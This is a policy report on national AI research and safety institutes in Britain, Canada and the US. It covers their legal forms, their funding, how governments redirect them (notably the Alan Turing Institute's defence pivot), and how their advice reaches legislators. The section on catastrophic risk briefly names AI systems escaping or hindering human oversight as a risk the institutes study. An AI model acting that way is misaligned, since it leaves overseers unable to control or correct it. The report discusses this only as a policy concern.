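# National AI research institutes as intermediaries between labs, academia and lawmakers

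## What the institutes are and how their knowledge reaches a legislature

National AI institutes are publicly backed organisations that study artificial intelligence (AI). Some are national research institutes, such as Mila in Montreal or the Alan Turing Institute in London. These are legally independent centres that work with universities, train researchers and help companies use AI. Others are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test the most advanced AI models and advise the state on their risks. Both kinds act as intermediaries between the academics who study AI, the legislators who may regulate it, and the frontier labs, which are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

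Few legislators can judge a technical claim about an AI model for themselves, so it matters who explains it to them. The institutes are well placed to do this, but it is harder to establish whether they change what legislators do. A grant, a seat on a panel or a meeting with a minister is evidence only that an institute had an opportunity to influence policy. Evidence that it did so is rarer, and usually takes the form of a committee report that adopts a witness's proposal and cites the witness.

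### The research institutes

Canada's three institutes grew out of a fear of losing AI researchers. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a federally funded non-profit that began supporting AI research in 1983, when work on machine learning (programs that learn from data instead of following written rules) could still end an academic career. Once the approach succeeded, American companies began hiring the researchers. In March 2013, Google bought a year-old start-up founded by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, and others followed. *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022) recounts how university administrators then joined company executives in lobbying the federal government for money.

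The March 2017 federal budget gave CIFAR $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The money was meant to attract, retain and train researchers, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Geography was also a factor. David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, told Hemmadi of "active regional lobbies", and the programme ended up with three hubs, each with a famous scientist in the top research post: Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at Mila, and Richard Sutton at Amii in Edmonton. Only Vector was new. Bengio had started Mila as a university laboratory in 1993, and Amii began in 2002 as a machine learning centre at the University of Alberta.

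All three are non-profits with their own boards, and all have received both federal and provincial money. They were not created to advise Parliament. In the strategy's first phase, CIFAR had the task closest to that role, which was to increase understanding of the effects of advances in AI. The second phase, from 2021, put more weight on helping businesses adopt the technology. If legislators now want to hear from these institutes, it is mostly because some very prominent scientists stayed in Canada as a result of a policy meant to retain them.

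George Osborne, then Britain's chancellor, announced the Alan Turing Institute in 2014 as a national centre for data science, and it opened in 2015. Its six founding members were the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public agency that funds research. Its remit expanded to include AI in 2017. The institute is both a charity regulated by the Charity Commission and a company limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders (MACC Hub, *The Alan Turing Institute*).

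Trustees govern the Alan Turing Institute. When one of its professors joined the board in November 2024, the University of Edinburgh described the board as independent members plus one nominee from each founding member. EPSRC could therefore nominate at most one trustee, but it has had far more leverage than one vote would give it. EPSRC (2024) published a review whose most important condition for further funding was a change in the institute's governance, and the institute then revised its governance with its founding universities' agreement (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). The institute advertises for independent board members. In July 2026 it was advertising for a new chair who understood what AI means for defence and national security and who held or would obtain security clearance (Perrett Laver, *Chair 8506*).

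### The safety institutes

The safety institutes meet a different need, which is for governments to independently check what the labs tell them. Ministers in several countries realised they could not do this after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the UK technology secretary presented to Parliament, the companies that built the most advanced systems ran most of the tests on them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require secret information.

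Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), with the stated mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three initial jobs were to evaluate models, do safety research and help others share information. According to the paper, developers had no clear channel for telling government what they knew, and competition law and worries about intellectual property kept them from telling one another. The institute could serve as a "trusted intermediary". It would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or have responsibility for decisions to release a model. UK AISI can therefore find a danger but has no power to act on it, so its effect depends almost entirely on whether others act on its findings.

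UK AISI is also part of the state it advises. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the prime minister broke up that department in July 2026, responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The following month, Henry de Zoete, who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute, became its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

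Its American counterpart (US CAISI) also dates from November 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its leadership has been less stable than that of UK AISI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department then picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head ever since, though the Senate confirmed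 Raman only for the NIST post (ANSI, 2026). Two former officials have since told the Associated Press that the White House is now part of the chain of command, because the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

Canada followed in November 2024 with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, an office in the federal industry department. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes two streams of research. CIFAR manages projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that the government wants. This arrangement ties Canada's research institutes to its safety institute, and Mila, Vector and Amii all had representatives on the council that CIFAR (2024) announced to guide the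 academic stream. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the safety institute's capacity to evaluate AI models.

| Institute | Began | Legal form | Who chooses its leaders | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | 2015 | Charity and company limited by guarantee | Board of independent trustees and founding members' nominees | Its members, the Charity Commission, and EPSRC as funder |
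| Mila | 1993; national institute from 2017 | Non-profit | Its own board | Its board; CIFAR and Quebec as funders |
| Vector | 2017 | Non-profit | Its own board | Its board; CIFAR and Ontario as funders |
| Amii | 2002; national institute from 2017 | Non-profit | Its own board | Its board; CIFAR and Alberta as funders |
| UK AISI | 2023 | Part of central government | The government | Cabinet Office ministers |
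| US CAISI | 2023 | Part of NIST | Commerce Department | NIST and the commerce secretary; informally, by former officials' account, a White House office |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Office in a federal department | The department | The minister for AI |

No legislature appears in the last two columns. The US Congress, by contrast, had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. All seven institutes here reach legislators from outside the legislature, most of them through a government.

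### Boundary organisations, policy brokers and honest brokers

Scholars of science advice have several names for a body in this position, and the names are easy to confuse.

In 2001, the political scientist David Guston described the *boundary organisation*, which sits between science and politics and is accountable to each separately. People from both sides take part in its work, along with professionals who mediate between them, and it produces things both sides can use for their own ends, such as a standard test or an agreed scale of risk. The *policy broker* comes from Paul Sabatier's 1988 work on long-running policy disputes. Sabatier saw these disputes as contests between coalitions of officials, companies, campaigners and researchers, each held together by shared beliefs. Policy brokers are the few actors between the coalitions whose main concern is to limit the conflict and find a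 compromise. Roger Pielke's *honest broker*, from his 2007 book of that name, tries to widen or at least clarify a decision-maker's range of options. Pielke contrasted this role with the issue advocate, who argues for one option, and the science arbiter, who answers factual questions and leaves policy alone.

Suppose an institute finds that a new AI model helps people with no laboratory training grow a dangerous virus, and that a parliamentary committee is working on a bill about AI testing.

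A boundary organisation would bring biologists and the committee's staff together to agree on what counts as meaningful help. The result might be a test protocol that the biologists could publish and the committee could write into the bill, and both groups could hold the organisation to account if it did the job badly. A policy broker would start from the dispute. If the labs opposed any compulsory testing and campaigners wanted a ban on such models, the broker might get both to accept compulsory tests for the few most capable models, with a deadline so that the tests could not delay a release indefinitely. An honest broker would give the committee a list of options, with the likely costs and effects of each, and let the committee choose. The options would be to leave things as they are, rely on voluntary agreements, make firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, require tests before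 release, or license the developers.

Guston's idea describes where an organisation sits and who can hold it to account, Sabatier's describes what an actor is trying to achieve, and Pielke's describes what the advice contains. One institute could fit all three descriptions, but the roles can conflict, since a broker who has just persuaded two camps to compromise has little reason to remind the committee of other options. No list of options is complete, so an honest broker also has to decide what to leave out. Pielke thought a panel with differing views would do this better than a lone expert.

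The real institutes fit these models only partly. The Alan Turing Institute comes fairly close to Guston's description, with university nominees on its board and a public funder that sets conditions, but on the political side it answers to a research agency rather than to Parliament. UK AISI has a clear link to ministers but no equally formal link to the scientific community. When it tests a model and reports the result without proposing a policy, Pielke would call it a science arbiter. This work is useful, but someone else has to tell legislators what they could do about the result.

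### The routes into a legislature

The most visible route is *oral testimony*. In Britain, a select committee, a cross-party group of members of Parliament, questions witnesses and reports on a department or subject. Canada's parliamentary committees do similar work and also review bills line by line. The committee picks the witnesses and publishes the transcript. Under the British government's guidance, the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants, including UK AISI staff, give evidence on behalf of ministers. A professor at the Alan Turing Institute is not covered by these rules and can tell a committee that the government is wrong.

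Almost anyone can submit *written evidence*. An institute can send it without an invitation, and committees normally publish it, but members may never read it.

*Briefings* are harder to trace because most leave no public record. Canada publishes some of the notes that officials write to prepare ministers for questions in the House of Commons, and the one on the Canadian AI Safety Institute shows how detail can be lost along the way. The background pages, supplied by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, mention disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and the development of bioweapons. The suggested reply for the minister, Evan Solomon, names no specific risk and describes safety as a way to build public trust. Solomon may not have used the reply, but a member of Parliament who heard it would have learned very little about the dangers.

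A government may also carry an institute's knowledge into the legislature through *bills and ministerial statements*. The main example is Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. Scientists who want to shape a bill before its first reading have to reach the ministers who draft it, and advisory posts help. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* that the AI council Prime Minister Mark Carney named in October 2026 includes Bengio and Jordan Jacobs, a co-founder of Vector. A seat on the council gives access to the government, but any effect on Parliament is indirect.

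*Published reports* reach legislators without a minister's help, as long as the institute keeps publishing them. US CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News. Some documents go to both ministers and the public. UK AISI's two senior officials wrote to the prime minister in November 2026, and the institute published the letter on its website, where any member of Parliament could read it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

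The remaining route is *the press*, which matters most when the other routes are closed. Congress could learn of US CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House because two former government employees spoke to a journalist on condition of anonymity.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

In this report, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Examples include an AI-assisted biological attack and an AI system escaping the oversight of the people running it. Existential risk is the most severe form of catastrophic risk, the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin. Present harms are those that AI systems already do to particular people, such as when a biased tool rejects a job applicant or a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account.

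Harms such as voice-cloning fraud differ from catastrophes such as loss of control over AI in scale, in whether anyone can repair the damage, and in the evidence that a legislator can hope to see. For an intermediary, the difference in evidence may be the most important. A victim of voice-cloning fraud can describe it to a committee. A loss-of-control catastrophe has not happened, so the case has to rest on laboratory tests, smaller incidents and expert argument, much of which comes from the labs or from institutes that the labs allow to test their models. Legislators would therefore struggle to find out about loss of control without an AI institute, though they don't need one to find out about fraud.

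The boundary is blurred in places, because the same hacking skill in a model can serve a petty theft or an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Governments have made their own choices about which risks their institutes cover. In 2023 the UK government gave its institute four subjects for early testing: capabilities that help malicious people, such as knowledge of biology or hacking; effects on society, including bias and invasion of privacy; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of control. The remit in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* covers impersonation and fraud as well as systems that may "hinder human oversight". Elissa Strome, who directed the national strategy at CIFAR, told The Logic that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks, but the first two long-term research projects in its academic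 stream deal with fabricated content in the courts and bias against speakers of minority dialects. US CAISI has a narrower list. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its national security evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the examples do not include loss of control.

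These remits set the limits of what an institute may study. Within them, its work depends on what funders will pay for, which models the labs let outsiders test, and which researchers it can hire and keep. What legislators then hear depends on who brings experts and politicians together, and on who testifies. The invented warning about the virus could fail at any of these points. Funders might not pay for the test, the lab might withhold the model, or the one biologist who could have run the trial might have left for a company. Even if the institute did the work, the committee might call someone else to testify.

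## Government grants and the power to redirect an institute

A government that funds an institute can influence what its researchers study without telling them what to conclude. It usually does this through ordinary grant-making, in public and often for good reasons.

The funder sets the sum and period of the grant, the conditions the institute must meet to receive the money, and the results it must promise in return. The funder later reviews the work and renews the grant, cuts it or changes its purpose. Managers know this in advance, so long before the decision they can work out which projects a reviewer will like and start dropping the rest. This last step is the hardest to document, because the funder gives no order and the only record is a decision by the institute's own board.

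A government can steer an institute a lot just by setting targets for its grant. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada publishes a summary of its C$28 million agreement with the Vector Institute, which runs from February 2022 to March 2027. The department expects Vector to help partner organisations adopt or commercialise AI, teach their employees new skills and generate economic and social benefits. The wider programme also aims to encourage responsible use of AI, but the expected results do not include testing models for dangerous capabilities or informing Parliament. Vector's researchers are free to do either, but it won't help Vector meet its targets.

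A funder has the most leverage when it provides *core funding*, which is not tied to one project and covers an institute's executives, lawyers, computer systems and rent. An institute that loses this funding may be unable to run any projects, whereas losing a project grant ends only that project.

### The review and the £100 million award

The Alan Turing Institute gets its core funding from EPSRC, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's public research funders. In 2023 EPSRC asked a panel of outside experts to review the institute's first five years of operation and its plans for the next five. In the resulting *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel praised the research but reported that some academics felt excluded and others saw the institute as a competitor. It concluded that the governance still reflected a time when the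 founding universities were the main funders, and that financial oversight was too weak to give assurance about how the institute spent all its public money.

The panel recommended further core funding of at least £15 million a year, on four conditions. The institute had to revise its governance, clarify the main activities and expected outcomes of its new strategy, Turing 2.0, write a business plan for carrying it out, and produce a five-year financial plan. The strategy focused on defence and national security, the environment, and health.

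The governance condition quickly changed how the board is chosen. Each founding member used to appoint its own trustee. Since February 2024, members have only been able to nominate candidates, and the board makes the final choice, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The board must have at least as many independent trustees as members' nominees, and its independent chair has a casting vote. These rules protect the institute from its universities much more than from the government. Kedar Pandya, the EPSRC executive responsible for the review, is an advisory member of the board but not a trustee.

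In May 2024, EPSRC awarded the Alan Turing Institute £100 million over five years, from April 2024 to March 2029. The annual amount starts at £18 million and rises by £1 million each year to £22 million. Some press coverage has made the total look like an annual sum. The BBC, for example, wrote in *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* that the institute "receives £100m from the government", without giving a period. The average is £20 million a year, double the core grant of £10 million in 2023-24.

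The award gave the institute five years of funding, subject to a review after two or three years.

### How much one renewal decision controls

The institute's accounts can be used to estimate how much money depends on EPSRC's decision. In the year to March 2025, the core grant provided £17.8 million after small adjustments, or 36% of the £49.0 million income of the institute and its trading subsidiary.

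The 36% understates EPSRC's power, because the institute cannot spend much of its other income freely. Money from the Gates Foundation for research on national identity systems, for instance, cannot pay for the finance department. The general fund, which trustees can spend on anything that furthers the charity's aims, took in £20.9 million that year, and 85% of that came from the core grant.

If the grant had stopped and everything else had stayed the same, the general fund would have had an income of £3.1 million a year and spending of £16.1 million, a gap of £13.0 million. The institute's free reserves of £11.1 million would have covered that gap for about ten months. In practice, trustees would start cutting spending well before the reserves ran out, and even a hint that the grant might not continue could prompt them to do so.

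The state also pays the institute in other ways. The research councils, including EPSRC, provided £22.7 million. The subsidiary that runs the institute's defence and security programme brought in another £14.4 million. That programme's partners include the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5. These two sources made up about three quarters of total income. So the institute had strong financial links to the defence establishment before any minister asked it to do more defence work.

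### Seventy-eight projects and a letter

In the 2024-25 annual report, the chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote that the institute had reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to "close, spin out or complete" 78 of them. Innes attributed the decisions to the board's new strategy, "in line with conditions" that EPSRC had set after the 2023 review.

The closures were already under way in July 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, sent the letter that Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* credits for them. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* reposted a news report from that spring that the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of 101 initiatives. On 19 May, Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that at least 21 projects were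 closing, according to Hansard's *Science and Innovation* (2025). BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* cites an April interview in which the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. These accounts disagree about the scale of the cuts. Kyle may have influenced later decisions, but EPSRC's conditions and the managers' response to them had already started the closures.

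Kyle's letter to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the trustees, was still unusually direct. Kyle asked the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (roughly, AI that Britain can build and control for itself) at the centre of its work. Its other activity "would need to be reoriented" to support this. Kyle suggested a change of leadership and made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. Kyle wrote that the institute should keep the money it needed for its reforms, but that its longer-term funding could be reviewed in 2026. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) adds that Kyle expected the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government funding from 2026-27.

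British law offers little protection against this kind of pressure. The Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into statute in 2017, holds that decisions on individual research proposals are best made through expert evaluation. But Kyle's letter was about the purpose of a whole institute, and core funding gives a government a say in that.

Gurr and Innes replied on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" defence work but said that strong work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). Gurr also said that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus". The board then commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the institute could best support the government's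 defence and intelligence ambitions.

Innes's resignation became public in early September. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) quotes Innes as saying that the reorganisation was concluding and that it was "the right time for new leadership". Kyle, the minister, had wanted new leaders, but so had many of the charity's staff, so the resignation cannot be attributed to ministerial pressure alone.

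Kyle left the department soon afterwards, but the pressure continued. In April 2026 the midway review panel reported "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but found that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel recommended that the institute adopt a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, bring back external scientific advice, and agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC. UKRI said it would work with the incoming chief executive on a plan by September 2026 and then have it independently assessed.

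The new chief executive was George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that "national resilience" would be the institute's main focus. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises the interview. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review, more favourable than the previous verdict, had found "positive progress" and an institute on the right trajectory. This may be the assessment that UKRI had promised, as the timing fits.

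The sequence is good evidence of government influence. A minister made a written demand and linked it to funding, the funder's review then recommended much the same thing, and the institute adopted it. In August 2025 the institute's leaders were still resisting a single focus, and fourteen months later the chief executive announced one. With ten months of reserves, the institute was not in a strong position to disagree. Its leaders may also have been partly persuaded, since there was a real case for more defence research while Britain was raising its military spending.

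### What closed

The annual report gives the total of 78 but does not list the projects. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the closures included work on online safety, the housing crisis and health inequality, which are present harms or social policy issues rather than catastrophic risks. A smaller project on catastrophic risk could be among the 78, but there is no sign that the government shut down a major programme on loss of control at the institute.

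Some of the surviving work is relevant to catastrophic risk. The institute began a new mission to defend power grids, water systems and transport networks from cyberattacks, and it is a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, industry and universities. A fund for safe and ethical AI still held £637,000 in March 2025. The redirection probably strengthened the institute's work on AI-assisted attacks by hostile states and criminals, but it did nothing comparable for the risk that AI systems escape human control. Williamson has also questioned claims that AI could wipe out humanity, having seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry quote. There is no evidence that ministers wanted a sceptic for the job, but a government that makes resilience and defence an institute's mission will tend to get leaders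 whose expertise is in foreign adversaries.

The more serious loss for legislators may have been in policy research. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* describes a staff meeting after Innes's resignation at which Gurr and other leaders allegedly said that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. If the account is right, managers were choosing research by guessing what the funder wanted. The institute kept a small policy function, which the annual report describes as "working flexibly in response to demand". That would suit a committee that already knows what to ask, but it is a poor way to warn legislators early about dangers they haven't heard of and so wouldn't ask about.

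### Value for money and independence

The government had a reasonable case. According to Hansard, Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the 2023 review had found the institute "spread thinly across a broad area", and by then it had some 65 university partners. Some of the 2023 panel's interviewees thought that a single university could have carried out the institute's programmes, although others disagreed. If one could have, the public was paying for an extra headquarters and getting little extra research. Critics also faulted the institute for being slow to work on large language models. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) noted that a report by Tony Blair and William Hague had recommended winding it down. Kyle wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, a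 sensible test for a national institute.

The staff were unhappy with their own management as well as with the government. In December 2024, 93 of them signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership. In August 2025 whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission. They warned that the threat to the institute's funding could cause it to collapse, and accused its leaders of misusing public funds, failing to deliver on its mission and overseeing a toxic culture. About 50 of the more than 400 employees had just learned that they might lose their jobs. Gurr and Innes said they had not seen the complaint and were committed to "honesty, integrity and transparency". By early September the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, which is a step short of a formal inquiry and does not imply that a charity has done anything wrong.

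The whistleblowers and Kyle agreed that the leaders should go, so this was not simply a fight between independent scientists and a meddling minister. The best argument for the Alan Turing Institute's independence is that it is a charity, and its trustees must serve its stated purpose, "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in data science. Defence research can serve that purpose, but the trustees have to decide that for themselves, which is hard to do freely when most of the institute's unrestricted income is under threat. EPSRC's own panel had written that a national institute should be "independent and impartial", with a board able to protect its impartiality.

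The government was inconsistent in calling the institute independent. When peers asked about the closures in May 2025, Vallance said the institute was an independent organisation that was handling the process internally. UKRI gave the same reason for not investigating an earlier anonymous complaint. It passed the complaint to the institute's whistleblowing team, and an independent investigation found no concerns. In a written answer in September, which Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces, Vallance defended UKRI's handling of the complaint and stressed the need for value for money. Between Vallance's two statements, Kyle had told the institute what to research and suggested new leaders.

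A funder can reasonably decide what it wants to buy and leave personnel disputes to the employer, but the arrangement left the staff with few people to complain to. The funder would not investigate, the managers were the subject of the complaint, and the Charity Commission enforces charity law, which has little bearing on whether an institute is studying the right risks.

### Canada's larger and looser grants

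Canada has steered its institutes more gently, mostly by deciding which activities to pay for. The C$125 million of 2017 went largely to research chairs (funded posts for leading academics). The 2021 budget added C$443.8 million over ten years. *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that this included C$162.2 million over a decade for academic talent and C$185 million over five years for commercialisation. Funding chairs for ten years gives researchers considerable freedom, because a minister who dislikes what a professor tells a committee cannot easily do anything about it. The commercialisation money gives the institutes less freedom, because it is shorter-term and comes with targets like Vector's.

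In July 2025 Mila, Vector, Amii and CIFAR jointly asked Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, for another C$434 million. The request became public in January 2026, after Hemmadi obtained it through an access to information request. It had four parts:

- C$186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036
- C$108 million to renew the commercialisation programmes
- C$75 million for a venture fund to invest in companies that scientists start
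- C$65 million to administer and run the strategy

The institutes argued that foreign companies and universities were hiring away Canada's researchers, and that after March 2026 the country would have "no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment". They also reported that their commercialisation programmes had beaten their targets, and that 1,856 firms had taken part and contributed C$37 million of their own money.

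The government did not grant the request in its November 2025 budget, but its new national strategy of 2026, *AI for All*, met a good part of it. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* reported that the number of chairs would rise from 143 to nearly 200, and that the three institutes would receive C$130 million for commercialisation, C$22 million more than they had asked for. Some of that money will pay for a founders-in-residence programme for new entrepreneurs. Mila launched its own venture fund in January 2026 with Inovia Capital, an investment firm, without waiting for a federal one. They aim to raise US$100 million.

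No Canadian minister is known to have sent these institutes anything like Kyle's letter. This may be partly because the institutes have other funders, including their provinces and, in Vector's case, corporate sponsors, and partly because they were already offering what the government wanted. Their proposal was about talent, companies and Canada's "AI sovereignty", and none of its four parts was specifically for AI safety. Some of the chairs would go to safety researchers, but the institutes evidently did not think safety was the argument most likely to bring in money.

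### Asking for money while giving advice

The July 2025 proposal arrived while Solomon's department was preparing to rewrite the national AI strategy, so the institutes were asking for money from a minister who also needed expert advice on the strategy. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, was also a member of Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence when the strategy came out, and praised its expansion of the chairs programme, which benefits Amii.

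None of this is improper. Governments should consult people who know about AI, and in a country with three national AI institutes, many of those people will work for one of them. Linke may well be right about the chairs. But an outsider has trouble telling whether an institute recommends more research funding because the country needs it or because the institute does.

Silence is probably a bigger danger than outright dishonesty. For example, an institute's director might think a government bill would do little to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack, three months before the same government decides whether to renew the institute. The director could avoid trouble without lying by talking to the committee about skills and investment, where everyone agrees, and leaving the bill's weaknesses to another witness. The transcript would contain nothing false and nobody would notice the omission,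 so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

The effect is weaker for academics with secure posts, who have less to lose than chief executives, and the most famous of them can attract funding wherever they go. A government may also want to hear about dangers, in which case a warning could help an institute's finances. As a partial remedy, the 2023 panel in Britain suggested that the Alan Turing Institute define whether it was advising the government or doing commissioned research, and keep a clear register of interests. Legislators could then see which witnesses have applications pending, but not what those witnesses had decided not to mention.

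### The budgets of the safety institutes

The Canadian AI Safety Institute began with C$50 million over five years from the April 2024 federal budget. The new commercialisation money for Mila, Vector and Amii is more than two and a half times that total. CIFAR manages the academic projects that receive part of the safety budget, and it was also one of the four bodies that asked for the C$434 million. It helps decide which safety questions Canadian academics study, and it depends on the same government to fund much of its other AI work. That gives CIFAR a reason to avoid safety projects that might displease a minister, although there is no evidence that it has turned one down for that reason.

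Britain spends far more, with UK AISI advertising funding of £66 million a year, over three times the Alan Turing Institute's average annual core grant. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million exceeds the Turing Institute's five-year core grant. The announcement followed several months of public concern over security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

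Because UK AISI is part of the government, a minister can redirect it without a grant review. Kyle did so in February 2025, five months before writing to Gurr. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, he announced that "Security" was replacing "Safety" in the institute's name. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons select committee on science, innovation and technology, in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

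At the Alan Turing Institute, a similar change of emphasis took more than a year and involved trustees, an outside adviser, a funder's review and a new chief executive. The institute's independence slowed the government down and put much of the argument on the public record, but did not allow the institute to refuse. UK AISI has no trustees who could object, and its staff cannot take a dispute about its direction to the Charity Commission.

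UK AISI is better funded than the Turing Institute and has a clearer mandate to study catastrophic risk. Ministers have protected that work because they want it, which gives UK AISI a different financial incentive from the Turing Institute's. Its budget grew when ministers were worried about AI, so a sceptical legislator could suspect it of exaggerating dangers, just as a worried one could suspect a research institute of playing them down. Both suspicions are good reasons for a committee to ask to see the test results behind a warning, though neither is proof of bias.

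## Corporate sponsors and philanthropic donors

Canada's research institutes also take money from companies, some of which sell the technology that legislators may regulate. The Vector Institute is the easiest to study because it publishes its accounts and the names of its sponsors. In 2017 it also published its sponsorship prices.

### Who sponsors Vector

When Vector opened in March 2017, more than 30 companies had together pledged over C$80 million over ten years. The launch announcement, Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto to Anchor Canada* (2017), set out four sponsorship tiers. Platinum sponsors committed C$5 million, Gold sponsors C$2.5 million and Silver sponsors C$500,000, while Bronze sponsors, mostly start-ups, paid C$20,000 a year. Google was not on the list, but Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Vector aims to build an AI supercluster*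 (2017) reported that Google and the chip-maker NVIDIA had signed up for C$5 million each.

Ed Clark, a former chief executive of TD Bank who still chairs Vector's board, recruited sponsors by phoning the heads of some of Canada's biggest companies. He told Balakrishnan (2022) in *The Vector Institute at five* that an appeal to the national interest "only takes you so far in business", and that companies then ask what they will get out of it.

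Most sponsors evidently got enough in return to renew their support. In June 2022, 24 founding sponsors extended their support to 2027 for a total of about C$40 million, or about C$330,000 per company per year, according to Vector Institute's *Ontario strengthens its AI Ecosystem leadership position by extending partnerships* (2022). Only two of the 26 paying sponsors that could have renewed did not. This count excludes bronze sponsors, which since 2018 have given services, such as technical presentations, instead of money.

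Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* lists the current sponsors:

| Tier | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| Platinum | BMO, CIBC, Google, Loblaw, NVIDIA, RBC, Scotiabank, TD, Thomson Reuters |
| Gold | Accenture, Air Canada, Bell, Boehringer Ingelheim, Canadian Tire, CN, Deloitte, EY, Georgian, Hitachi Rail, KPMG, KT Corporation, Magna, PwC, Roche, Sun Life, TELUS, Unilever |
| Silver | EllisDon, Linamar |
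| Bronze | 19 smaller technology companies, including Cohere |

The top three tiers contain 29 companies, including five banks, five accounting or consulting firms, and two large retailers. Google is the only frontier lab among them. NVIDIA sells chips to the labs, and Cohere, a Toronto company, builds language models but is in the tier that gives services. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta do not appear in any tier. Shopify is also missing, although it was one of the 24 companies that renewed in 2022, so Vector may not receive the whole C$40 million.

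### Sponsors' share of Vector's income

Sponsors provide about a quarter of Vector's income, and their share has roughly halved since the institute's first full year. The percentages below are industry income divided by total income.

| Year to March | Total income (C$ million) | From industry (C$ million) | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 52% |
| 2019 | 29.5 | 12.5 | 42% |
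| 2020 | 27.4 | 8.7 | 32% |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 33% |
| 2022 | 33.6 | 9.7 | 29% |
| 2024 | 35.3 | 9.9 | 28% |
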